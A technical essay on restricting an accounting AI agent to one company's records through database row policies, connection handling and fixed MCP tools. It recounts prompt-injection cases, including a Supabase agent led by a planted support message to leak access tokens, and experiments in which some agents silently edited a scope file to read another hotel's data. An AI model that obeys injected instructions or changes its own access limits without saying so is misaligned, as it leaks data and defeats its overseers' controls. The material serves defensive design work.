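Delegated access stops the agent from reading records that the user may not read. In the earlier example, the shared assistant could read all 60,000 ledger lines under its own identity. When B's accountant used it, delegated access would block the 56,000 lines that belong to A and C. It would block nothing for the nightly agent, which can read only B's 4,000 lines, because the accountant may already read all of them. It might still improve the log by recording who asked for each run.

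A narrow service principal keeps the agent from reading records that the user may read but the agent doesn't need. Delegated access, in which the agent acts with the user's permissions, can't replace it for payroll and bank details, because some users are entitled to read both. The shared assistant therefore needs an identity that excludes those tables for everybody and a check on which companies each user may access.

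Some accounting products can't combine the agent's permissions with the user's. The group could then run a separate assistant for each company, using an account that can read only that company's books, and open it only to people who may read that ledger. Staff who work for two companies would have to switch between assistants, and somebody would have to keep the lists of users up to date, but company B's accountant couldn't use B's assistant to reach company C's customers.

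## The case for enforcing read scope in the database

A database has to look up the ledger lines, whatever program the agent uses to request them. If the database itself adds the company filter, the agent gets only company B's lines, even when it writes a careless query or follows an instruction hidden in a payment reference. Fei, Yang and colleagues would keep enforcement in the database because it applies the filter consistently.

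Baig and colleagues compared two places to put the filter in their hotel system. In the version they run, one module of the application adds the filter to every query, so a programmer can't forget it. But code that opens its own connection to the database can still read every hotel's data. In the other version, the application's account has no permission on the tables and can read only views that contain the filter. A query that names a table directly gets an error. They tried this version on a local database because changing the production one required approval.

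Accounting software often signs in to its database under a single account, so the database can't distinguish the agent's requests from the accountant's or apply separate rules to them. The agent therefore needs its own database login, either to the accounting database or to a copy used for reports. Vendors of hosted accounting products often don't allow this. A direct login also bypasses the accounting software's own checks, as in the SAP example, so the database permissions have to replace them.

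### Restricting B's agent in PostgreSQL

PostgreSQL, an open-source database, has two kinds of control that suit this job. A grant gives a role (a user or group) permission to use a table or some of its columns. A row policy limits which rows the role can see. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* explains that the database normally checks the policy on each row before applying any conditions from the query.

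Suppose the agent connects directly to the group's database to read, and still submits its drafts through the accounting system. An administrator who owns the tables could set up its login like this:

```sql
-- 1. Create a login for this agent alone.
CREATE ROLE b_recon LOGIN NOSUPERUSER NOBYPASSRLS;

-- 2. Remove permissions that every role would otherwise share.
REVOKE ALL ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA public FROM PUBLIC;
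REVOKE EXECUTE ON ALL ROUTINES IN SCHEMA public FROM PUBLIC;
REVOKE TEMPORARY ON DATABASE group_books FROM PUBLIC;
ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES REVOKE EXECUTE ON ROUTINES FROM PUBLIC;

-- 3. Let the agent read six columns of the ledger.
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA public TO b_recon;
GRANT SELECT (entity_id, account, date, amount, description, vendor_id)
  ON gl_entry TO b_recon;

-- 4. Offer the names of B's suppliers and nothing else about them.
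CREATE VIEW b_vendor_name WITH (security_barrier = true) AS
  SELECT vendor_id, name FROM vendor WHERE entity_id = 'B';
GRANT SELECT ON b_vendor_name TO b_recon;

-- 5. Limit the agent to B's rows, and keep the accounting software working.
CREATE POLICY b_recon_read ON gl_entry
  FOR SELECT TO b_recon USING (entity_id = 'B');
CREATE POLICY b_recon_limit ON gl_entry AS RESTRICTIVE
  FOR SELECT TO b_recon USING (entity_id = 'B');
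CREATE POLICY accounting_all ON gl_entry
  TO accounting_app USING (true);
ALTER TABLE gl_entry ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
```

`PUBLIC` in step 2 means every role, including roles created later. According to Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, a copy of the PostgreSQL manual, `PUBLIC` gets no access to new tables by default, but it can run new functions and create temporary tables. The first `REVOKE` therefore matters only if somebody has granted table access to everyone. Before running step 2, the administrator should check which programs rely on the shared permissions and grant them what they need by name. The last line of step 2 covers only functions that the same administrator creates later, so anyone else who creates functions has to run it too.

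Step 3 names the permitted columns because if an administrator grants the whole table and then revokes one column, the role can still read that column, according to PostgreSQL's *GRANT*. The agent's permissions combine those granted to it directly, those it inherits from other roles and those granted to `PUBLIC`.

The view in step 4 runs with its owner's permissions, so the agent can read supplier names without any access to the `vendor` table. Without the `security_barrier` option, PostgreSQL might apply the agent's conditions before the view's own filter. PostgreSQL's *Rules and Privileges* gives an example in which a function that takes little compute runs before the filter and prints every hidden row. Built-in functions can also reveal hidden values, because many conversion errors include the value that couldn't be converted. If the agent tried to turn supplier names into numbers, the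 error message could contain the name of one of A's suppliers.

Step 5 creates the policies before turning on row security. A table with row security but no policy returns no rows except to exempt roles, so the opposite order could briefly make the ledger look empty to the accounting software.

`b_recon` has a second, seemingly redundant policy to guard against a later mistake. PostgreSQL combines ordinary policies with OR. If somebody fixes a broken report by adding a policy with the condition `true` and forgets to name a role, the new policy applies to everyone. With only the first policy in place, B's agent could then read all 60,000 lines. The second policy is restrictive, and PostgreSQL combines restrictive policies with AND, so it still limits the agent to B.

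### Running the faulty query again

The faulty query from the earlier example had no `WHERE` clause and returned all 60,000 lines. Under the new login, it and some similar queries give these results:

| Query by `b_recon` | Result |
|---|---|
| `SELECT account, date, amount, description FROM gl_entry;` | 4,000 rows, all B's |
| The same query with `WHERE entity_id = 'A' OR true` | 4,000 rows, all B's |
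| The same query with `WHERE entity_id = 'A'` | No rows and no error |
| `SELECT * FROM gl_entry;` | `permission denied for table gl_entry` |
| `SELECT * FROM payroll_line;` | `permission denied for table payroll_line` |
| `SELECT name, phone FROM vendor;` | `permission denied for table vendor` |

The fourth query fails because the asterisk requests every column and the agent may read only six. The error message refers to the whole table, so the agent might wrongly conclude that it can't read the ledger at all. Its instructions should list the columns it can use.

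The agent can still discover that `payroll_line` exists, because PostgreSQL lets roles look up table names in its system catalogs. That name reveals little, but a table named after a planned redundancy or acquisition would reveal more.

Row policies can also mislead an honest agent, because they hide rows from query results without any notice. If somebody asks for the group's total cash, the agent may add up the cash accounts, get B's €95,000 and present it as the figure for all three companies. Telling the agent in its instructions that it can see only B's books would reduce this risk.

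The agent should also use a `LEFT JOIN` when joining the ledger to `b_vendor_name`. This keeps every payment and leaves the name blank when the supplier's record belongs to A. An ordinary join would drop such a payment, and the reconciliation would then show a difference that doesn't exist.

### The same limit in SQL Server

Microsoft's SQL Server uses a function to decide which rows to return and a security policy to attach that function to a table. The function often reads the company from the session context, a set of values stored with the connection:

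```sql
CREATE FUNCTION dbo.may_read_entity (@entity_id varchar(10))
RETURNS TABLE WITH SCHEMABINDING AS
RETURN SELECT 1 AS allowed
       WHERE @entity_id = CAST(SESSION_CONTEXT(N'entity_id') AS varchar(10));
GO
CREATE SECURITY POLICY dbo.ledger_by_entity
ADD FILTER PREDICATE dbo.may_read_entity(entity_id) ON dbo.gl_entry
WITH (STATE = ON);
GO
-- The program runs this before the agent's first query.
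EXEC sp_set_session_context
  @key = N'entity_id', @value = N'B', @read_only = 1;
```

Once the program sets the value with `@read_only = 1`, nobody can change it until the program closes the connection or returns it to a shared pool. If the program doesn't set the value, the comparison fails for every row and the agent gets an empty ledger. Baig and colleagues confirmed that result on a local installation. But an agent that can run its own SQL before the value is set could set it to any company, so the program must set it before handing the connection over.

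SQL Server applies this filter to the table's owner and to database administrators too, although they can change or remove the policy. PostgreSQL exempts both by default.

### A fixed company or a session variable

An administrator can build a variable version in PostgreSQL as well. The policy's condition would be `entity_id = current_setting('app.entity_id', true)`, and the program would run `SET app.entity_id = 'B'` before the agent's queries. One login could then serve A, B and C without a policy for each agent.

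But an agent that writes its own SQL can also run `SET app.entity_id = 'A'`. Revoking its permission to use `SET` doesn't prevent this. According to Crunchy Data, that permission matters only for settings that normally require a superuser, an account that can do almost anything in the database. MySQL's user variables have the same weakness, because the application's account can change them at any time.

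Some agents change a limit when they can. In one experiment by Baig and colleagues, agents had a tool that could read only the hotel chosen for the session, and the choice was stored in a file. In 12 of 56 trials where a user gave a plausible reason for wanting another hotel's figures, the agent changed the hotel by editing the file or writing a new one. The agent didn't mention the change in any of those 12 answers. Eleven of the 12 trials used Gemini 3.1 Pro and one used GPT-5.4-mini, while agents using Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models never changed the hotel. The experiment stored the limit in a file rather than a database variable, but a variable takes less effort to change.

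The agent can't change the constant in B's policy this way because the constant is part of the table's definition, which only the owner or a superuser can alter. To change it, the agent would have to switch to a different role. That would be easy if the program signed in under a powerful login and then ran `SET ROLE b_recon`, because the agent could undo the switch with `RESET ROLE`. The program should therefore sign in as `b_recon` from the start.

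A constant also avoids a timing problem that can occur when a policy looks up each user's permitted companies in another table. PostgreSQL's documentation describes a case where an administrator changes someone's permissions and a protected row at the same moment. A query that started before the change may check the old permissions but return the row's new contents.

### When programs share connections

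Opening a database connection takes time, so many systems keep a pool of open connections and reuse them. If company A's program sets the company to A on a connection, and the pool then gives that connection to company B's agent without clearing the setting, B's agent reads A's ledger. The SQL is correct, so the error doesn't appear in a log that records only the queries.

Baig and colleagues avoided this by opening a new connection for every request. They had assumed the delay would be negligible, but it was 638 milliseconds per request, about 21 times as long as a typical filtered query. They measured this over a private network link, which probably made connecting slower than it would be elsewhere. They now think it would be better to clear the value each time a request takes a connection from the pool, but they haven't built this because a mistake in the clearing would cause the leak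 they wanted to avoid.

The delay hardly matters for B's nightly job. Opening a new connection for each of 400 queries would add only about four minutes, and the agent can instead open one connection of its own and keep it for the whole run.

PgBouncer, a widely used connection pool for PostgreSQL, can lend a program a connection for a single transaction, a group of statements that the database treats as one unit. PgBouncer's feature list for earlier versions said never to use the `SET` command in this mode. According to the PgBouncer changelog, until version 1.26.0, released on September 23, 2026, one program could change certain settings for the next program on the same connection. One was `search_path`, which determines where PostgreSQL looks for a table when a query gives only its name. If A and B had separate `gl_entry` tables and programs used `search_path` to choose between them, a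 normal-looking query from B's agent could have returned A's lines.

PgBouncer 1.26.0 tracks `search_path` for each program, but only with PostgreSQL 18 or later, and users have since reported bugs in the feature. It doesn't solve the problem for `app.entity_id`, because the database server doesn't report variables the group defines itself. According to Pigsty's copy of the PgBouncer documentation, PgBouncer ignores later changes to any setting the server doesn't report to it. A program that needs such a variable can set it with `SET LOCAL`, which lasts only until the transaction ends.

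A policy tied to `b_recon` avoids all this, because PgBouncer normally keeps separate connections for each database user. But if an administrator has set up the pool to sign in as one fixed user for everybody, PostgreSQL would apply that user's policies instead of those for `b_recon`.

The policy also depends on the connection pooler authenticating users correctly. PgBouncer versions 1.17.0 to 1.26.0 had a flaw that, in some configurations, let someone with one user's password sign in as another user, including a superuser. Groups that connect agents through PgBouncer should install version 1.26.1, which fixes the flaw, because otherwise someone who steals the agent's password might be able to read the payroll.

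### What escapes row policies in PostgreSQL

A correct policy can still have no effect on the agent, usually because the agent connects under the wrong login or reads the table through something that has more permissions than the agent.

| What escapes the policy | How the agent could benefit | How to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The table's owner | The agent uses the login that created the tables | Use a separate login, or set `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY` on the table |
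| A superuser | An engineer uses the administrator's login for a trial and leaves it there | Use a separate login, since `FORCE` doesn't affect superusers |
| A role with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute | The agent shares a login meant for backups | Use a separate login, since `FORCE` doesn't affect this role either |
| A role that can switch to one of the above | The agent belongs to an administrators' group and runs `SET ROLE` | Don't make the agent a member of other roles |
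| A view that runs with its owner's permissions | The agent may read a report that covers the whole group | Set `security_invoker` on the view |
| A function that runs with its owner's permissions | The agent calls a function that returns payroll totals | Revoke `EXECUTE` from `PUBLIC` and grant it by name |

If the accounting software signs in as the table's owner, setting `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY` can stop it from working, because the owner will then see no rows unless a policy allows it. It is safer to give the agent a different login and use `FORCE` as an extra precaution.

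Views are the easiest exemption to miss, because nobody has to give the agent a powerful login. *View permissions and row-level security in PostgreSQL*, from the PostgreSQL consultancy CYBERTEC, describes a user who has no permission on a table but can still read its rows through a view. PostgreSQL checks the row policies against the view's owner, who is exempt from them. In the invented group, the owner of `gl_entry` might create a view of monthly totals for the finance director. If B's agent were then allowed to read that view, it would get totals for all three companies.

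PostgreSQL's *CREATE VIEW* explains that a view with `security_invoker` set uses the permissions and policies of whoever runs the query. B's agent would then see only B's totals, provided it also had permission to read the columns the view uses. The view of supplier names in step 4 deliberately omits this setting because it needs its owner's permissions to read the `vendor` table, so it has to contain its own filter for B.

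Even when a query is correctly filtered, someone could estimate the number of hidden rows from how long the query takes or from `EXPLAIN`, a command that shows the query's execution plan, according to the PostgreSQL documentation. For a reconciliation agent this is a small risk, since the number of lines in A's ledger is far less sensitive than their contents.

### Supabase's exempt agent

In a well-known case from 2025, security researchers built a test customer support application on Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases and offers an MCP server for connecting agents to them. The application's tables had row policies, but the developer's coding agent connected under an administrative identity that was exempt from them.

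The researchers posed as an attacker and submitted a support message containing instructions for the agent. When the developer asked the agent to look at recent messages, it followed the attacker's instructions, read a private table of access tokens and copied the tokens into the support conversation, where the attacker could see them. The row policies still applied to customers and support staff, but the agent could read everything.

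Supabase responded by recommending read-only mode in its documentation and adding a warning to query results that the model should not follow instructions in the data. Read-only mode would have stopped the agent from writing the tokens into the conversation, but the agent could still have read them and might have sent them out through another tool. The warning works only if the model obeys it. Neither change makes row policies apply to an exempt identity, so a group that uses such a server still has to give the agent a login like `b_recon`.

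### How quickly the database can filter

A filter for one company is a single comparison, but an assistant for users who work with several companies needs a filter that accepts a list. How the database checks that list can greatly affect speed.

Baig and colleagues measured this in MySQL, on their largest table with an index on the hotel column. An index lets the database go straight to one hotel's rows without reading everybody's. The researchers stored a list of three hotels with the connection and tested two ways of using it:

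1. The query passed the hotel number from each row to a function that checked whether the list contained it. MySQL couldn't use the index to find the right rows and had to read all of it, which took a median of 5,781 milliseconds.
2. The query turned the list into a small temporary table and joined it to the large one. MySQL looked up each of the three hotels in the index, which took 101 milliseconds.

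Both queries returned the same result, but the first took 57 times as long. A list written directly into the query was slightly faster than the join, at 81 milliseconds, but the application would have to add that filter to every query, which database enforcement is meant to make unnecessary.

The faster method works only with an index, and about a fifth of the tables that the agents could read had none on the hotel column. MySQL read those tables in full with every method. One older table stored its hotel numbers as text, so comparing them with ordinary numbers also prevented MySQL from finding rows efficiently.

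The time also depended on how many hotels the list contained:

| Hotels in the list | Filter added by the application | Filter in the form that database views would use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,378 ms | 186 ms |
| 3 | 444 ms | 383 ms |
| 10 | 1,065 ms | 892 ms |
| 15 | 10,005 ms | Not measured |
| 20 | 10,117 ms | 1,549 ms |

The application's filter became more than nine times slower when the list grew from 10 to 15 hotels. MySQL had switched from the index on hotels to one on deleted records, because the application also excludes those from every query. The researchers think a combined index on both columns would fix this, but they couldn't create one on the read-only test copy. The filter for database views slowed gradually, so in this system the safer method was also faster for long lists.

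B's policy compares `entity_id` with one constant, so the database doesn't have to unpack a list or check each row against it. If `entity_id` is indexed, the database can go directly to B's rows. Adding companies to the group doesn't make the comparison more complex. A query for one company can still be slow, though. In the first row of the table, MySQL used an unusually slow method to apply the application's filter to one hotel. PostgreSQL plans queries differently, so these times don't predict how B's policy would perform there. With only 60,000 lines, nobody is likely to notice a difference in speed.

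Row policies can slow down a query because they stop PostgreSQL from using an index for a condition that might reveal hidden values, such as one that can repeat a value in an error message. Searching a large ledger for part of a description could therefore take longer. The agent can reduce the work by narrowing the search to a range of dates first.

An assistant for a bookkeeper who works for both A and B could avoid lists by running the query once under each company's login. The program would choose the logins after checking who the user is. This is manageable for two or three companies but would be slow and awkward for fifty.

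### Giving the agent a separate copy

The group can also put B's records in a separate database and let the agent connect only to that. Even if an engineer accidentally made the agent a superuser there, it couldn't read A's ledger or anybody's salary, because the database wouldn't contain them. This also works with database systems that have no row policies, such as MySQL.

The simplest version is a job that copies B's ledger lines and supplier names every night at 1:30. Its main drawback is that the copy goes out of date. If B's accountant posts a bank charge at 1:45, the agent won't see it at 2:00 and may draft a correction for an entry that already exists. She would probably catch one duplicate in the morning, but if the job failed three nights in a row, there could be dozens. The job should record when it last succeeded, and the program should not start the agent if the last successful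 copy is too old.

PostgreSQL can also continuously send changes in selected rows and columns to another database. That usually reduces the delay to seconds, but somebody has to monitor it, and a change to the ledger's structure can interrupt it.

A second database has to be backed up, updated and secured like the first. When a developer adds a column to the ledger, somebody has to decide whether the copy needs it. When the group deletes records from the original, it also has to delete them from the copy, especially if a ledger description contains somebody's name.

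The copying job itself can make the same mistake as the agent. If a programmer leaves out the condition for B, the job copies all 60,000 lines, and the agent can read every one because its permissions assume that the copy contains only B's. The table in the copy can be made to reject them:

```sql
CREATE TABLE gl_entry (
  entity_id   text NOT NULL CHECK (entity_id = 'B'),
  account     text NOT NULL,
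  date        date NOT NULL,
  amount      numeric NOT NULL,
  description text,
  vendor_id   integer
);
```

If the job tries to insert one of A's lines, the database returns an error. The `NOT NULL` is needed because a line with no company would otherwise pass the check. The job can also sign in to the original database as a role with the same row policy as `b_recon`, so that it can't read A's lines.

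A policy can cause the opposite error if somebody runs a full backup under a limited role. The backup would contain only B's lines and might look complete until somebody tried to restore it. PostgreSQL's `row_security = off` setting prevents this by keeping the policy in place but making a query fail if the policy would have hidden any rows.

For B's nightly reconciliation, a row policy is probably enough if the group runs its own PostgreSQL database and can give the agent a separate login. A copy makes more sense if the group can't change the accounting database or if many people can change its permissions. A copy also suits work on closed months, because a copy of September's ledger made in late October is unlikely to be missing anything.

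## The case for giving the agent fixed tools and no database access

The login `b_recon` limits what the agent can query, but the agent still writes its own SQL, and its program still holds a database password. An engineer can take both away by putting a tool server between the agent and the database. The server holds the password, and the agent can only call the functions the server offers. The agent can't request company A's books if no function takes a company as input, and it can't request payroll or bank details if no function returns them.

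Agentic CPA describes an arrangement like this for Business Central. Each tool runs as a separate service that, for each call, fetches a credential from a key store, carries out one operation and returns the result. An attacker who took over the agent's own program would find no accounting credentials there. The blog estimates that this adds at most 50 milliseconds per call, which would come to 20 seconds over a night with 400 calls.

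The agent's program still needs a credential, usually a token, to identify itself to the tool server. Someone who stole that token could call the same tools as the agent but couldn't open the database directly.

### The same request through three tools

Under MCP, each tool has a name and a schema that lists the inputs it accepts, and the model chooses their values. An engineer could give the model access to the ledger through `run_sql(query)`, `get_ledger(entity_id, month)` or `get_ledger(month)`.

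Suppose one agent reconciles the books of companies A and B, so its credential covers both. Tonight it is working on B. The group's sign-in service has also issued a token for this run that names only B, for use with `get_ledger(month)`. The tool server's database login can read everything. A payment reference contains an instruction to copy A's September ledger into the notes to a draft, and the agent tries to follow it.

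| Tool | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `run_sql(query)` | `run_sql("SELECT * FROM gl_entry WHERE entity_id = 'A'")` | A's lines; a similar query would return C's lines or the payroll |
| `get_ledger(entity_id, month)` | `get_ledger("A", "2026-09")` | A's September lines, because the credential covers A; the server would refuse the same call for C |
| `get_ledger(month)` | `get_ledger("2026-09")` | B's September lines, because the server takes the company from the token |

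If the agent added a company to the last call anyway, the server would reject it, because the schema has no such input.

Real products include all three kinds of tool. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* lists `execute_sql_readonly`, which runs any valid read-only query with the permissions of the signed-in database user. SShadowS's *business-central-mcp*, a third-party server for Business Central, has many tools that accept a company as an input and one that switches the session to another company.

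Microsoft's server for Business Central is closer to `get_ledger(month)`. The connection settings specify the company, and Microsoft explains that the server creates one tool for each operation an administrator allows on a page. If the administrator allows only reading on the customer page, the server creates a tool that lists customers and none that changes them. But the connection settings also name the configuration that contains the list of allowed operations. Microsoft's *Connect to Business Central MCP Server with Visual Studio Code* says that leaving out this name gives read-only access to all API pages. Visual Studio Code keeps the settings in a file on the user's computer, so an agent that could edit the file might change the company or remove the name, leaving the user's permissions as the only limit.

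### Why checking the company isn't enough

`get_ledger(entity_id, month)` includes the check a careful programmer would write. That check works well in ordinary software, where the program's code or a user's click determines the company. To change the company, an attacker would have to alter the code or steal a credential. But an agent chooses the company based on everything in its context, including text that strangers wrote.

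Baig and colleagues set out the consequence formally. Let E(p) be the set of companies that credential p covers. The server returns company t's records whenever t is in E(p), so an attacker who controls the agent's calls can reach

reachable records = ⋃ records(t), for every t in E(p).

The agent that reconciles A and B can reach both companies' books, even on a night when it needs only B's. The server correctly allows this because the agent is authorized for both. If the credential covers only B, the agent can reach only B's records and the server's check is enough. The choice of tool signature therefore matters most for shared agents and for assistants whose users work with several companies.

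Baig and colleagues call such an agent a "stochastic deputy", a version of Hardy's confused deputy. It has authority over more records than the current request needs, nothing guarantees that it will choose the right ones, and it receives instructions and data in the same stream of text. Telling it to choose more carefully adds another instruction to that stream, where an attacker can insert conflicting ones. They therefore propose taking the choice of records away from the agent.

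### How the design works

The design has five parts:

1. No tool has an input that selects a hotel.
2. The server reads the permitted hotels from a signed token and ignores any other claim about identity.
3. Code below the tools, or the database itself, adds the hotel filter to every query.
4. The same filter applies to every hotel-specific table that a query joins.
5. One output function removes personal fields from every result.

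For the invented group, `get_ledger` might look like this in simplified Python:

```python
def get_ledger(month, session):
    companies = verify_token(session.token).companies
    query = Query("gl_entry", companies)
    query.join("vendor", columns=["name"])
    query.where(month=month)
    return remove_private_fields(run(query))
```

The model supplies only `month`. The server supplies `session`, which doesn't appear in the schema.

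Some frameworks can fill in protected inputs automatically. Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* describes authenticated parameters, which take their values from the user's sign-in token. An engineer could make the company one of these parameters, so the model wouldn't choose it.

In the hotel system, each permission in the token is a group name containing a hotel's number. During development, Baig and colleagues found that their code accepted digits from other scripts, such as Arabic-Indic numerals, and converted them to ordinary numbers, so two group names that looked different to an administrator could give access to the same hotel. The code now accepts only the digits 0 to 9, without leading zeros.

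In the version the company runs, tools can't pass SQL text to the database module. They have to use a query builder, which requires a list of permitted hotels and always filters by it. If the list is empty, the builder adds the condition `1 = 0`, which is never true, so the query returns nothing. If it left out the filter instead, the query would return every hotel's records.

The builder also handles joins, which could otherwise expose another hotel's guests. A programmer names the table to join. The builder rejects tables that aren't on an approved list, adds the hotel condition and records the table in the audit log.

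### Removing fields from the output

The output function masks email addresses and telephone numbers and reduces dates of birth to the year. It leaves guests' names visible because reception staff need to know who is arriving. Every result passes through this function, so it also covers tools added later. It has no off switch because somebody might turn it off and forget about it.

Baig and colleagues tested the function on 500 randomly chosen records. It masked every telephone number, shortened every date of birth, and left no unmasked fragment of six or more characters from any email address or telephone number.

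The function identifies private fields by column name, so it masks a hotel's public switchboard number if the column is called `phone` and misses private data in a column with an uninformative name. Like permission rules of the form "everything except", it lets through anything that isn't listed. If a developer added supplier account numbers to the ledger tool's results in a column called `ref2`, the function would not mask them.

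For B's agent, the output function could instead pass only an approved list of fields: account, date, amount, description and supplier name. The tool also shouldn't request account numbers or salaries from the database. The output function would then matter only if the query contained a mistake.

### Holding an agent to one company

The design's stated guarantee limits the agent to the hotels its credential covers, which is weaker than the removal of the company input suggests. If the credential covers companies A and B, the `get_ledger` function above returns lines from both, even when the agent is working on only one.

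When a tool works on one hotel out of several, Baig and colleagues have the agent first call another tool that lists the permitted hotels. The agent picks one, and the server checks the choice. This blocks hotels the agent has no permission for, but a hidden instruction could still make it switch to another permitted hotel.

The group should limit an agent to company B by giving it a token that covers only B. For the nightly job, a scheduled program can request that token before the agent starts. An assistant can show the accountant a menu of companies and get a new token when she picks a company. The agent does not choose the company in either case. When she switches to A, the program should also start a new conversation, because B's records would otherwise stay in the agent's context.

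### What happened in 373 trials

Baig and colleagues tested the effect of removing the hotel input. They ran 373 trials with eight model configurations, including Claude Opus 5, three GPT-5.6 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two small open-weight models. The agent worked for one hotel but had a credential that covered three. It used one of three interfaces: a tool with a hotel input that the server checked, the same tool with a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data, or a tool with no hotel input. The researchers judged the outcome from the server's log rather than the agent's own account.

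In the most realistic test, the user said they were preparing a comparison and asked for the same figures for another hotel.

| Interface | Trials | Calls for another hotel that the tool answered | Trials in which another hotel's data came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel input, checked by the server | 41 | All 26 that agents attempted | 26 |
| The same, with a standing instruction | 33 | None attempted | 0 |
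| No hotel input | 56 | None | 12 |

The 26 answers show that the server's check couldn't limit the agent to its current hotel. They weren't necessarily harmful leaks, because the credential also covered the other hotel and a real manager might have had a good reason to compare the two. The server could not check whether this user had such a reason.

The standing instruction did better than the earlier benchmarks might suggest, but only Claude and GPT-5.6 configurations received it. The GPT-5.6 models had also declined all 15 of these requests without the instruction, so their 15 trials are weak evidence of its effect. Claude's results are more informative because it retrieved the other hotel's data in all 18 trials without the instruction and in none of the 18 with it. Even when the 33 trials with the instruction are combined, the true failure rate could be as high as 10% at 95% confidence.

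When the tools had no hotel input, no tool call crossed the boundary. The 12 failures happened because the experiment stored the scope where the agent could alter it. In the production system, a signed token carries the scope, and an agent can't create a valid one without the signing key. Removing an input restricts only what the agent can do through the tool, so the group also has to protect the scope and withhold any other access that could get around the tool. B's reconciliation agent can work without a command line or permission to edit files, so an engineer should leave both out.

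The researchers also tried two blatant injections. One looked like an official system order, and the other was in a guest note that the tool returned. With the checked hotel input, 46 of 132 such trials leaked, or 35%, but the results varied greatly by model:

| Model | Blatant injections that caused a leak |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 26 |
| Three GPT-5.6 models | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 18 of 36 |
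| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27 of 36 |
| Two small open-weight models | 1 of 4 |

Claude refused every obvious attack but carried out every plausible request, so a company that tested it only with obvious attacks would be misled. The two GPT rows also show how much the failure rate can change when a company switches to another model from the same vendor.

The other two interfaces had no leaks in 108 trials with these injections. Baig and colleagues take this as evidence that the design withstands blatant injection. But all 108 trials used Claude or GPT-5.6 models, which had already refused the same injections when the tool had a hotel input. The evidence would be stronger if the trials had included Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini.

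The number of trials also varied widely, from 126 for Claude to only four for each small open-weight model, so the overall percentages depend heavily on which models the researchers ran most often. But the reason for removing the hotel input doesn't depend on those percentages, because a tool without that input can't pass on the agent's choice of hotel, whichever model is using it.

### Checks on the system itself

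The query builder relies on a handwritten list of tables. For each one, the list specifies which column identifies the hotel, whether that column contains text or numbers, and whether the table marks records as deleted instead of removing them. Baig and colleagues found three wrong flags in this list. One indicated that a table didn't mark deleted records when it did, so tools had been returning deleted records as if they were current.

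A mistake like that in B's ledger could make the agent draft corrections for entries the accountant had already cancelled. If the `vendor` table were wrongly listed as shared by all companies, the builder would leave out the company filter and return A's and C's suppliers too.

The researchers now compare the list with the live database on every test run. The program checks that each hotel column exists and has the stated type, that the deletion flags are correct, and that the queries run. All 84 checks passed in the reported run. The group could run the same comparison after every update to its accounting software, because an update can add or rename columns while the list stays the same.

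The researchers also found a test that could not fail. It was supposed to show that extra query conditions couldn't widen the agent's access, but it was hard-coded to pass whatever the database returned. They replaced it with a test that tries four such conditions and checks which hotels' records come back. In all four cases, the database returned only the permitted hotel's records.

The researchers also checked the deployed server's code and found that every tool that reads the database uses the builder. When they queried every approved table under one real account, the server returned only hotels that the account could access. It also rejected seven requests with missing, altered or otherwise invalid credentials, but the researchers didn't test whether it would accept a newly issued valid token.

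The paper is a preprint about one company's system, which uses the weaker of the two enforcement modes, filtering data in the application rather than the database. A group that adopts the design should have its tool server sign in as a limited role such as `b_recon`, so that a programming mistake in a tool can't expose A's ledger.

### The same limit for document search

An accounting agent may also search documents such as invoices and contracts. Search software ranks documents by how well they match a question, so a search by company B's agent may return company A's invoice first. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) proposes labelling each document with its owner when it enters the system and filtering by that label during the search. Several companies can then share one language model, because the server removes other companies' documents before the model sees the results.

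The researchers, who work at Red Hat, tested this in OGX, an open-source system for running agents. They created 300 documents for three invented departments and ran 300 searches for another department's material. At least one forbidden passage came back in 98% to 100% of these searches without the filter, and in none with it. The filter also blocked all 90 prompt injections they tried. Without it, 62% to 80% of them retrieved another department's documents.

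The agent's tool calls can run on the server or in the user's own program. When the two were compared, the filter stopped every leak in both arrangements, but a compromised program on the user's side could skip the filtered search and call an unfiltered one. When the calls run on the server, the user's program has no control over which search is used. Server-side tool calls added about three seconds per request, compared with about 19 milliseconds for the filtered search.

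Like the hotel system's design, this one assumes that the model may reveal anything it receives, so trusted code applies the limit before the model receives any data. Arceo and Narsing don't claim that the design protects against a compromised server. They tested it with invented documents and a simple stand-in for a real sign-in system.

The timing of the filter affects how well the search works. Some databases collect the best matches from all tenants and then discard the forbidden ones. If the top 25 matches all belong to A and C, B's agent gets nothing, even when B has a relevant invoice. In one test, this method leaked nothing, but the share of relevant passages that appeared in the top five fell from 100% with 100 passages to 0.2% with 50,000. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that apply the filter during the search.

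### Questions that no tool answers

The main objection to fixed tools is that somebody has to anticipate each question. B's accountant might ask which suppliers have raised their monthly charges by more than 10% since March. An agent with only `get_ledger(month)` could fetch several months and compare them, but this would be slow and would fill its context with thousands of lines. If the tool didn't return supplier names, the agent couldn't answer at all.

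Microsoft's experience supports the objection. Microsoft attributes the retirement of its older Dynamics 365 server, with its 13 fixed tools, to limits in scale and extensibility.

The group can allow unplanned queries without opening the whole database. Google Cloud's *Parameterized secure views overview* describes views for queries from untrusted sources, including queries that a model has written from a question in ordinary language. An engineer could adapt its example to the ledger:

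```sql
CREATE VIEW entity_ledger WITH (security_barrier) AS
  SELECT account, date, amount, description, vendor_id
  FROM gl_entry
  WHERE entity_id = $@entity_id;
```

A tool called `query_ledger(query)` would let the agent run any `SELECT` over this view. The server would set `$@entity_id` from the verified token and pass it to the database separately from the agent's query. If the agent added `WHERE entity_id = 'A'`, the query would fail because the view has no such column. With a second view for supplier names, the agent could answer the question about monthly charges in a single query.

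The view protects the other records only if the server's login can't read the underlying tables, so Google Cloud's *Secure and control access to application data using parameterized secure views* includes restricting access to those tables in its set-up steps. The syntax is specific to Google's database products, but a group running ordinary PostgreSQL can get much the same result with `run_sql(query)` if the tool server signs in as `b_recon`. In the earlier comparison, `run_sql` is dangerous because the server's login can read everything.

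If the agent can write its own queries, the database view must leave out private columns. A function that checks the output for a column called `phone` will miss the data if the agent's query renames that column `x`. The server should also limit how long a query can run and how many rows it can return.

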